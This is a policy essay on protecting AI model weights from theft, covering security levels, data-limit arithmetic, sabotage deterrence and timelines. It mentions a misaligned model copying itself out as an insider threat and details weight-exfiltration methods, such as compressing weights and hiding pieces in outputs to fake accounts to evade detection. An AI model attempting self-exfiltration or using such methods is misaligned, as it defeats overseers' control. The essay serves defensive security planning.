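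These incidents are good evidence that protecting weights leaves a large danger untouched, but not that protection makes the danger worse. Protection would do that only if a theft reduced the danger, and the developer still has the model after a theft. Suppose a reckless developer has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a much more careful thief has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the theft raises the chance of at least one disaster from 30% to 33.5%. The theft would help only if the thief used its copy to stop the developer, or to find and publicise faults that the developer had hidden. Outside testers can look for those faults without a theft.

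When the developer is reckless and alignment is hard, protecting the weights probably has a V of around zero. It still hinders criminals and may stop the model from copying itself out, but it is a poor use of an entire budget.

Outside oversight deals with the problem more directly. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that the developers that signed a voluntary White House accord in September agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories. The column also proposes that each developer use at least 75% of its computing power to serve customers and researchers instead of building its next model. It cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% this way. This limit would be weak, though, because a developer could meet it without slowing its research. A company with 100,000 chips, 60,000 of them doing research, could comply by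 buying another 140,000 chips for customers.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would address models that developers use only internally. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, say whether internal use was involved, and regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Such reports matter more as security improves, because outsiders know least about models that stay inside the company.

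### Who controls a protected lead

If alignment is easy, the model obeys, and the danger comes from the people giving it orders. Seizing a country by force has always required soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that can plan operations, break into computers and run an administration would reduce the number of people a plotter has to persuade. Better protection of the most capable model shrinks the group that could use it this way, perhaps to a company's executives or the circle around a head of government.

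Nobody has yet used exclusive access to an AI model to stage a coup, so the evidence for this risk consists of what models can do and how few people can use them. OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also gives a handful of people an offensive tool that nobody else can match or study.

Harder alignment adds the danger that a plotter hands power to a model with goals of its own. The plotter has to trust the AI to do the work, and cannot easily keep people around to check it because they might expose the plot.

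Theft by a rival might restore the balance of power between countries, since a government with its own copy of the model is harder to conquer or blackmail. But it would do very little for people living under the group that abuses the original. The most likely thieves are foreign states and criminal gangs, and a copy in their hands doesn't help the legislature, courts or press of the developer's country. Theft by a foreign state would also give its rulers the same means of control at home, leaving two concentrations of power instead of one.

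A better remedy is shared custody, in which no single person or body can release the weights, retrain the model or lift its restrictions. Suppose, for illustration, that three bodies hold the keys, any two of them must agree, and each has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the model. If they decide independently, the chance that two or more are willing is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a sole holder. The benefit disappears if the same president appoints all three. Shared custody also helps protect against theft, because a spy would have to recruit two custodians.

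Limits on use could help too, but only together with control over who may retrain the model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers the United States adopting a rule that its AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would bind itself so firmly. Insiders could also train such a rule away, just as a thief can train away a stolen model's refusals.

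### Sabotage instead of theft

A government that cannot steal a rival's model might attack the project instead. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the writers, among them the same Alexandr Wang, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works roughly like this:

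1. A state sees a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. It fears that the rival will then dominate it, or lose control of the AI and cause a disaster for everyone.
3. It threatens to sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert or digital attacks and moving on to physical ones if those fail.
4. The rival expects this and does not race ahead.

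Hendrycks and colleagues argue that security that makes a project impossible to disrupt is destabilising. They also think security that could withstand a superpower is implausible, but they want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their argument therefore counts against SL5 much more than against the lower levels.

A formal model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps explain why the nuclear comparison only goes so far. In a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than a threshold:

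threshold = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. With I at 1 and D at 100, the threshold for attacking is about 12 when π is 90% and 910 when π is 10%. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting sensible. In an AI race, the model assumes that whoever first builds an aligned and sufficiently powerful system dominates everyone else completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the leader's system is misaligned, the follower suffers the same disaster as the leader. Waiting is dangerous either way, which gives the follower a reason to race or to attack early.

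Complete domination is a strong assumption. Delaney thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon, since a country can keep its missile command systems off any network.

In this situation, weight theft can reduce the pressure to attack, because a government that expects to steal each new model may never fear falling far enough behind to justify an attack. Delaney lists this among the reasons China might not resort to sabotage, but cautions that China's chip shortage might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state unable to use cyberattacks or sabotage may see few other ways to survive against an opponent close to dominance.

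Delaney broke the prediction that MAIM will happen into three claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column gives the likely effect of near-perfect weight security.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Effect of near-perfect weight security |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Probably raises it, because China can no longer count on a copy |
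| China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Unclear: the motive grows, but the quiet methods work less well |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Probably lowers it, if work can continue in hardened sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that these threats or attacks will slow AI by six months or more. The chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that near-perfect security changed the three probabilities to 80%, 65% and 45%. The chance of an attack followed by a US retreat would fall only slightly, from 25% to 23%, but the chance of an attack without a retreat would rise from 17% to 29%. The second outcome could lead to war, and Delaney's 25% does not include it.

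The probabilities are one analyst's judgment, and other replies to the strategy are more sceptical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites several, including *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which Delaney wrote earlier with Peter Wildeford. One difficulty is that no clear line triggers an attack, because a developer can add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney notes the counterargument that vague threats also deter, and that small attacks can show where the line is before anyone fires a missile. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the strategy, arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think the right measures could make the resulting threats stabilising.

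*Against racing to AGI* predicts that even if MAIM works, better chips and algorithms will make deterrence temporary, although the delay would still give safety researchers more time. Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM could also fail because someone in the chain of command doesn't get the message.

A rival's decision to attack depends on its beliefs about alignment, which may be wrong. A government that thinks alignment is easy fears a superintelligence that obeys the United States, and one that thinks alignment is hard fears a superintelligence that no one controls. Sabotage is therefore a danger however difficult alignment is, but its effects depend on the actual difficulty. If alignment is easy, a six-month delay mainly postpones the benefits of AI. In the intermediate case, the delay might be long enough to prevent a disaster, provided the attack doesn't start a war.

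For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests not pursuing SL5, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it digitally instead of with missiles. He also suggests building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. But deliberately weak security is a crude way to give a rival access, because it also lets in other states and perhaps criminals. An intruder who can disrupt a training run may also be able to plant a hidden flaw in the model.

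Showing rivals what they need to know without giving them the weights seems a better approach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two assurances that states might want from each other. One is that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among them. The other is that, even if the balance shifts, no state's AI will threaten another's sovereignty, for example by undermining its nuclear deterrent. Scher and Thiergart explain that the hardware would be a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could restrict which other chips the AI chip works with, and its casing could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. This would address the technical half of the problem, but a government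 that already expects an attack might not trust any device its rival had helped to build.

### Feeling safe enough to hurry

Fear of theft can slow development. A government may hesitate to push for a model that could serve as a weapon if it expects a rival to have a copy within months. Good protection removes that reason to hesitate, and the faster development that follows may offset some of the safety gained.

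A little haste can cancel the benefit of protecting weights. Suppose protection cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, and one theft in ten leads to a disaster. Protection then lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points. If the developer or its government feels safer and skips precautions, and this adds three points to the risk from the original model, protection has done net harm. This is mainly a concern when alignment is of intermediate difficulty, because when alignment is easy the precautions matter less and skipping them adds little risk.

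There is little evidence that security makes developers hurry, and Anthropic's decision to delay training for more than a month while it improved its defences suggests the opposite. But Truthout quotes President Trump saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government with that attitude could easily treat a secure lead as a reason to press on.

False confidence in security is dangerous because a developer that doesn't know its weights have been stolen will plan around a lead it no longer has.

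As one remedy, Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could require companies to fix their vulnerability to theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, though no theft has been publicly confirmed. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and he expects the Democrats to have at least 56 and 250. But he counts the security requirement among the measures popular with both parties, some of which might win 70 or more Senate votes.

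A rule that makes AI development conditional on securing the weights slows a developer only until it meets the security standard, and then allows it to continue. Lawmakers would need a separate test of the model's behaviour to stop a company with excellent security from training a model it can't control.

### Security as a route to government control

Arguing for SL5 also means arguing for government involvement. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argued that commercial incentives might take companies to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not to SL5. Governments have the best hackers for testing defences, can do things that would be illegal for private testers, and can screen staff in ways that companies can't under employment law. Data centres also need armed guards. He added that every extra company is another place to attack, so security is easier with fewer projects.

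If followed far enough, that reasoning leads to one heavily guarded programme under one government, which is what people worried about concentrated power fear most. Ladish was "quite worried" about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology, and noted that the NSA and FBI had been hacked too. He favoured a partnership between the state and companies, possibly with some nationalisation, but admitted he had no clear plan for it.

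The American government has already shown that it can act quickly on security grounds. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the concern, which Anthropic understood to involve a way of bypassing part of the models' defences. The company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

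The order shows that officials can decide within hours who may use a model, without publicly explaining why, though it did not seize the company or its weights and did not concern weight theft. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to go much further and nationalise the AI companies, which he accuses of embedding themselves in the security state. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that calls for central control follow every major technological revolution, with safety and security among the usual justifications.

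Whether state control helps depends heavily on how difficult alignment is. If alignment is hard, a government that controlled every leading project could order a pause that competing companies would not agree to. If it is easy, the government would mostly gain an obedient and very powerful tool. However difficult alignment is, rivals would probably see a secret state programme as a military one, which would make them more tempted to sabotage it.

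A government can guard data centres and test defences without deciding what the model is for. If those jobs are kept separate, the developer would get protection it can't buy, and a legislature or court could still review orders about the model's use. Fist and colleagues would test any new rules by whether they create an apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The same test should apply to agencies. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective ways of checking what an AI project is doing. Security rules should let staff report abuses to someone outside the programme, even if it is secret.

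## Choosing a level of protection

RAND's levels don't specify how much protection a particular model needs. A developer can decide by asking what the model can do that freely downloadable models can't, who would want that ability enough to steal it, and what resources those people have. The right level is usually the lowest one that would stop them.

| What the model adds | Likely thieves | Reasonable level |
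|---|---|---|
| Little beyond what open-weight models already do | Opportunists | SL2 |
| Hacking or other dangerous skills that nobody can download yet | Criminal groups and insiders | SL3 |
| Months of progress for a rival state, or real help for a well-funded weapons programme | State hackers in their everyday operations | SL4 |
| Much of the work of building its own successor | The same states at full effort, and possibly the model itself | SL5 |

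SL5 is meant to stop operations that Thiergart and colleagues compare to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state would be unlikely to spend $1 billion just to avoid that cost. It would do so for a model it couldn't build itself, or couldn't build soon enough.

The table will become outdated in one respect. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable, so a developer that fears only criminals should still adopt a few SL4 measures.

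A developer that can't judge how hard alignment is has a strong case for SL3, which helps against criminals if alignment is easy and against a model that tries to copy itself out if alignment is hard. SL4 and SL5 mainly protect a lead over other states, and SL5 may also provoke sabotage, so the case for them depends on what the developer would do with its lead.

### What SL3 demands

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, or individual security requirements, for SL3. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, close to the 30 that were within reach of criminals and insiders according to its 2024 scores. RAND intends developers to introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

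The main change at SL3 is that even authorised staff can no longer read the whole weights file. RAND's 2024 report gives them three ways to work with the weights:

- They can use programs that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns text.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
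- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Certifying a program takes more than checking that it doesn't copy the weight file. An engineer can run a program that returns one weight at a time until it has returned them all. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal parts do, break the rule because they give full access to the weights. A laboratory moving to SL3 therefore has to change how its researchers work as well as its firewalls.

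RAND suggests that at most 100 people should have access to the limited-output servers, at most 50 should have access to the isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights. How many people should have access was one of the points its experts disagreed on most sharply. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

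Other SL3 measures aim at the same insiders. Two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The company screens everyone with access to the weights every six months. Its security team has at least two dozen members or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. An outside team of elite hackers receives employee credentials and tries to get the weights out. RAND also lists honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, although many experts think honeypots don't work.

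### SL4 as the step between

At SL3 a developer still trusts software that it has reviewed carefully. A state may know of flaws in that software that nobody else has found, so at SL4 the developer has to build its most important rules into hardware. To limit outgoing data, for example, it would use a cable that physically can't exceed the limit, because a hacker could change a limit set in software.

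The developer moves the weights to dedicated machines with a few controlled connections to the outside. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from these machines and may fill the USB ports with glue. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these conditions, so a developer that rents computing power may need its own rooms, staff and specialised equipment.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 were immature and didn't protect against physical tampering with the chip.

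The levels also differ in the number of independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in 100 would get through two layers and one in 10,000 would get through four. Real layers are never fully independent, since one corrupt administrator or faulty component may defeat several at once, so adding layers helps less than these figures suggest.

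SL4 also affects how the company is run. The developer vets its investors, because a shareholder can press for access, and occasionally tests employees' integrity. The security team has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. RAND expects many such conflicts, since SL4 reduces productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it.

### The draft standard for SL5

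The most detailed account of SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from leading AI laboratories, government security specialists and data centre operators. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, contains 43 controls in ten of NIST's control families. It has far fewer controls than the 262 for SL3 only because it is limited to measures that take years to arrange. A developer would also have to meet most existing high-security requirements.

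| Area | Main demands of the draft |
|---|---|
| Network | No connection to any outside network; weights confined to guarded enclaves inside it |
| Buildings | Windowless rooms, interlocking double doors, shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices |
| Chips | Hardware that protects the model even if the computer around it falls to a hacker |
| Staff | Five grades of trust, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each grade |
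| Suppliers | Continuous assessment, inspection for tampering, different makers for critical equipment |

An enclave is a sealed part of the network, within a single building, that contains the machines needing direct access to the weights. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run there, and nobody may write or change programs interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives under guard, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

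The enclaves would be a very awkward place to do research, so the draft puts most research outside them but still inside the closed network. AI models would write and run experiments there, on machines with limited privileges. If an experiment needed more data than the limit allowed, staff could process the results inside the enclave and send out a summary.

Only people with the highest trust level could enter the guarded rooms unescorted, and they would always have to go in pairs. The company would screen them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's checks can match a government security clearance, and say that developers may need government help. The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify its buildings, and leaves open whether that gives real assurance.

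Chips are another weak point. Part of the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the processor of the host computer, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to resist physical attack. A compromised host might also leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted on their own. The draft recommends that developers agree on security features with chip makers before a chip's design is final, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

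OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, so its demands were informed by people with experience in AI laboratories. They don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft counts a misaligned model as an insider threat but contains no measures specific to one, although many of its defences against spies would also apply to a model.

A model kept on a closed network can't serve the public over the internet, so this standard suits a model that its developer wants to use internally, especially one that does AI research.

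### Data centres that only run finished models

A simpler building could protect a model that has finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run such models, a task called inference. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, with data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only, between some of them. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging data between parts work as intended, which is feasible only because the design leaves out all nonessential features.

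RAND says developers could build these sites today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it said nobody could yet achieve SL5. Both judgments can be true, because running a fixed model is much easier to secure than training one or letting researchers experiment with it. But the new claim is about a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step.

The sites would have limited connections, software that doesn't change and few people allowed inside, which would rule out most commercial uses. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They protect a model only once it arrives, so a spy who had already copied the weights from the training site would still have them.

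### How slowly the data must leave

Both SL4 and SL5 rely on limiting outgoing data, but the draft SL5 standard does not specify the limit. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to copy out a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits), or less if they shrank the file first.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report compressing a model by a factor of 16 with little loss of ability. A terabyte of weights would shrink to 62.5 gigabytes, which would take about 14 hours to steal.

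Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, then compressed the remaining error the same way. They repaired the model by training it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training had used. A model with random weights did no better than chance after the same repair training, so the ability had survived in the compressed file.

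The result comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than a leading one. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell 1.6% when it was stored at 1.15 bits per weight. If the original used the usual 16 bits, that is about 14 times compression rather than 16. Larger models seem easier to compress. Brown and colleagues suggest that one with 70 billion weights might shrink 160 times, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the repaired model. A cautious defender should assume 16 times compression and also check what happens at 100 times.

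RAND's example for SL4 is a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size, partly because a thief may not need every part of the model. The table shows the effect of this assumption for a one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to steal, uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
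|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a year (5% of the file) | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 5 gigabytes a year (5% of a tenth of the file) | 200 years | 12.5 years | 2 years |

The limit should therefore start from the smallest copy that would still be useful:

highest safe speed = smallest useful copy ÷ time for which a stolen copy would be valuable

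If the smallest useful copy is 62.5 gigabytes and the developer wants copying it to take at least two years, the limit on outgoing data is about 8 kilobits a second, less than a thousandth of 10 megabits a second. The limit also has to apply to all accounts combined. In RAND's example for SL3, each researcher has a quota of one gigabyte a month, and there are at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than five years to take 62.5 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need less than six weeks.

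Limits this strict don't suit a public service. Brown and colleagues assume an average user of a text service receives ten pages, or roughly 30 kilobytes, a day. With a limit of 8 kilobits a second, a service could support fewer than 3,000 such users. A service with a million users sends out about 30 gigabytes a day, so a compressed copy of the model would be about as large as two days of normal traffic.

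Brown and colleagues model a theft in which an intruder who already controls the server sets up fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers they receive. The intruder could not use all of the server's traffic, because real customers would receive gibberish and complain. If the developer has the same chance p of noticing each day and the theft takes T days, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Suppose 10,000 fake accounts each receive a megabyte a day, the intruder can hide weights in a tenth of that data, and p is 1%. Stealing a terabyte of uncompressed weights takes 1,000 days, and the intruder has less than one chance in 20,000 of finishing. If the weights are compressed to 62.5 gigabytes, the theft takes 62.5 days and the chance rises to 53%.

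A developer that sells access to a model therefore has to rely more on detection than on the limit. Raising p from 1% to 5% in this example would cut the thief's chance from 53% to 4%. Brown and colleagues also favour forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that help identify a stolen copy. Watermarks are cheap but don't prevent theft. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data, with some calling them incredibly useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The answer seems to depend on the setting. By this arithmetic, a strict limit is practical for a closed research network but almost useless for a popular chatbot.

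Limits on the network don't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a drive, so SL3 already includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, and the higher levels ban phones near the machines and add guards.

### Rules that tie the level to what a model can do

Several developers have written rules in advance about which capabilities require which precautions. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers each level should stop, but did not yet specify concrete security measures. RAND's own levels can supply those measures.

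These policies let a company commit before a particular model, and the income from selling it, is at stake. But they depend on how well the company judges its own models, and a threshold based on hacking or weapons capabilities may be a poor guide to how much a rival state wants the model. A useful rule would specify the attacker as well as the capability, and what the company will do if the protection isn't ready. It would also apply as soon as the weights exist, since a model under test can be as valuable to a thief as one on sale.

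The AI capability most relevant to SL5 is doing AI research. Thiergart and colleagues say their standard is mainly for laboratories close to fully automating their own research. There is a good argument for applying it earlier, when AI multiplies research labour tenfold, because a rival that stole such a model would also gain the extra labour and could use it to close the rest of the gap.

"Tenfold" needs a careful definition. Ten times the labour does not mean ten times the progress, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. If, for illustration, progress grew with the square root of labour, ten times the labour would make progress only about three times faster. The case for SL5 would then be weaker but still substantial, since a seven-month lead would be worth almost two years of progress at the earlier pace.

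At that point spies would also want the new methods that the model was discovering. They might prefer to use the model secretly on the developer's own computers, so that they would not have to steal it or find chips to run it on. The developer would have to protect its methods and prevent unauthorised use soon after reaching SL5 for the weights.

A reasonable target for SL5 might be that a top-priority state operation has an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years, but that may be unrealistic for a file that staff and machines use every day. The isolation and supplier rules are also so burdensome that a company might adopt a weaker version and still call it SL5. A company unwilling to accept the full rules would do better to aim openly for a good SL4 and spend some of the savings on preparing for a theft, for example by helping the owners of critical software fix flaws that the model can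 find.

### Protecting the file but not what surrounds it

A system is only as secure as its easiest way in, so a developer can spend heavily on one part and stay at SL2 overall. The most obvious mistake is to encrypt the weights and neglect the keys. Encryption means guarding a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte, and limits on outgoing data can't stop the theft of something that small. Hackers broke into the password manager LastPass through an old flaw in media software on the home computer of an employee whose login gave access to the company's most sensitive secrets. RAND calls for keeping keys on dedicated machines at SL3, and the draft standard for SL5 requires two people to approve the most sensitive operations on the keys.

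Copies of a model outside the public service are also often poorly protected. RAND lists five places where a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and the premises of customers who run it themselves. Security teams concentrate on the public service because outsiders attack it constantly, but researchers need the most flexible access and often have the weakest controls. In one of RAND's examples, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Mistral's model leaked through a customer.

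Suppliers can also undermine a developer's security. In December 2022 attackers compromised a component used by PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building AI models, so people who trusted PyTorch could unknowingly install the attackers' code. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, and extends the monitoring to ordinary equipment such as air conditioners. A small supplier may not be able to afford that. The developer then has to pay for the supplier's security, do the work itself or keep the supplier away from the weights.

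## Deciding when to start

Reaching SL3 takes a year at most, but reaching SL5 takes several years, partly because some of what it requires doesn't exist yet. A developer that might need SL5 therefore has to start spending on it before there is proof that a model needs it, or accept a period in which a very valuable model is poorly protected.

### What takes years

The draft SL5 standard requires guarded rooms to have walls, floors and ceilings that form a barrier without gaps. Thiergart and colleagues want shielding against stray signals designed into the building from the start. The choice of site also matters, because guards must be able to answer an alarm within five minutes where staff leave protected material in the open, or within 15 minutes where they lock it away. Adding all this to a data centre that is already running would be slow and expensive.

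A new site also needs electricity. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, getting power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, although few countries do it faster. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* reports that the world's largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. These delays affect every large data centre, secure or not. A developer therefore adds little to the wait by including shielding in a site it is already building, but would have to wait again if it later needed a separate site.

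Developers have to settle an AI chip's security features with the manufacturer years before they can buy the chip. The draft describes a way to depend less on the manufacturer. A developer could let its chips run only a few large programs that it has checked for leaks, to stop an intruder from leaking weights through combinations of permitted operations. This may be harder to implement, though.

Vetting staff and securing suppliers are slow for different reasons. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argued that US government clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose engineers aren't American citizens. She also thought there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. A developer would instead have to run its own vetting, assess its critical suppliers, and write the same requirements into subcontractors' contracts. Some of the vetting may need new legal powers, and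 Nevo points to the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

Nobody can predict when the necessary research will be finished. Thiergart and colleagues say that learning to detect training data poisoned to corrupt a model will take breakthroughs, and they don't know whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand attack by a determined state. Ready-made standards are also scarce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still an initial public draft in July.

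### The estimates side by side

RAND (2024) says that developing and deploying the critical measures against the strongest attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave five years as an example of a long time and didn't calculate it from a schedule, but people often say that SL5 will take five years. Ladish made a narrower claim in February 2024, before the full report appeared. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said that some of the research and development might take as long as five years, and that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was right. An automatic summary posted with the talk turned this into a claim that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

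| Goal | Time | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| The most urgent protections for weights | Mostly within about a year | RAND, 2024 |
| SL3 | 6 to 12 months | RAND, August 2026 |
| Critical measures against the strongest states | Perhaps five years | RAND, 2024 |
| The tools to adopt SL5 if necessary | A sprint of 2 to 3 years | Nevo |
| The option of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch it on | Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 |
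| SL5 for sites that only run finished models | Developers can start building now | RAND, August 2026 |

These estimates are more consistent than they look. Five years from 2024 is 2029, the later of the Task Force's two target dates. The six months cover only the last step, once the buildings, chips and staff are ready. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, gives three to six months for that step. Both figures are aims, since no developer has made the switch.

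Sites that only run finished models can be ready sooner because they do so little. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) show how to design such a site. They listed the steps a data centre has to perform, removed every feature it could do without, and only then decided how to control what was left. Their design has no networking and tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

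Developers may move more slowly than the estimates suggest. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart guessed that most of the leading ones were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both were informal guesses by people outside the companies' security teams, but they suggest that a level RAND thinks a developer can reach in a year has taken longer in practice, probably because developers were also busy with other work.

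### When a state would make theft a top priority

SL5 is worth having once a very capable state would make stealing the weights a top priority. No state will announce this, so people preparing for it usually watch for when AI does most AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successor without human help. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the theft happens in February 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 on the default path.

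All these dates fall between 2027 and 2029, and all come from people who build advanced AI or whose work concerns its risks. Opinion outside this group is much more divided. Someone who doubts that present methods will lead to automated research could reasonably put the date in the late 2030s or beyond. A state might also try to steal a model before that point, because it can see a rival approaching it and may need time to get the stolen model running.

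### Two years exposed

The period in which a developer has a top-priority target without the protection for it is:

exposed time = preparation time − warning time

Preparation time is how long a developer takes to reach a security level after deciding to do so. Warning time is the period between the first evidence strong enough to persuade the budget-holder and the point when a state makes the theft a top priority. If preparation takes three years and warning time is one year, a developer that waits for that evidence is exposed for two years. If the chance of theft is 30% in each of those years, the chance that somebody steals the model during the gap is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

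The developer could avoid the gap by delaying training until it was ready, as Anthropic did for more than a month in 2026. But a two-year pause would probably put the developer behind its rivals, since the average lead that Epoch AI measured was seven months.

A year's warning would be enough to reach Security Level 3 (SL3), but there is no reason to wait for a warning, because criminals and dishonest employees already have a motive to steal today's models.

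Developers may get less than a year of warning that they need SL5, because new abilities can arrive suddenly, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills did. If progress towards automated research is as abrupt, the warning could be three months, and a developer that waited for it would be exposed for two years and nine months.

The decision also depends on when the threat arrives. The table compares a developer that starts a three-year programme in January 2027 with one that waits until a year before it does.

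| A state makes the theft a top priority in January of | Exposed time if work starts in January 2027 | Exposed time if work starts a year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2029 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 2030 | None | 2 years |
| 2032 | None, and SL5 is ready 2 years early | 2 years |
| 2035 | None, and SL5 is ready 5 years early | 2 years |

If all five dates are equally likely, starting in January 2027 leaves the developer exposed for about seven months on average, compared with two years if it waits for a warning. Starting now helps most if the threat arrives in the early 2030s. If the threat comes in 2028, the warning has effectively arrived already, so a developer that was waiting for it would start on the same day as one that wasn't. A developer confident of that date should start at once, but also needs measures that work sooner, such as a small site for running finished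 models or a decision not to train the most dangerous model yet.

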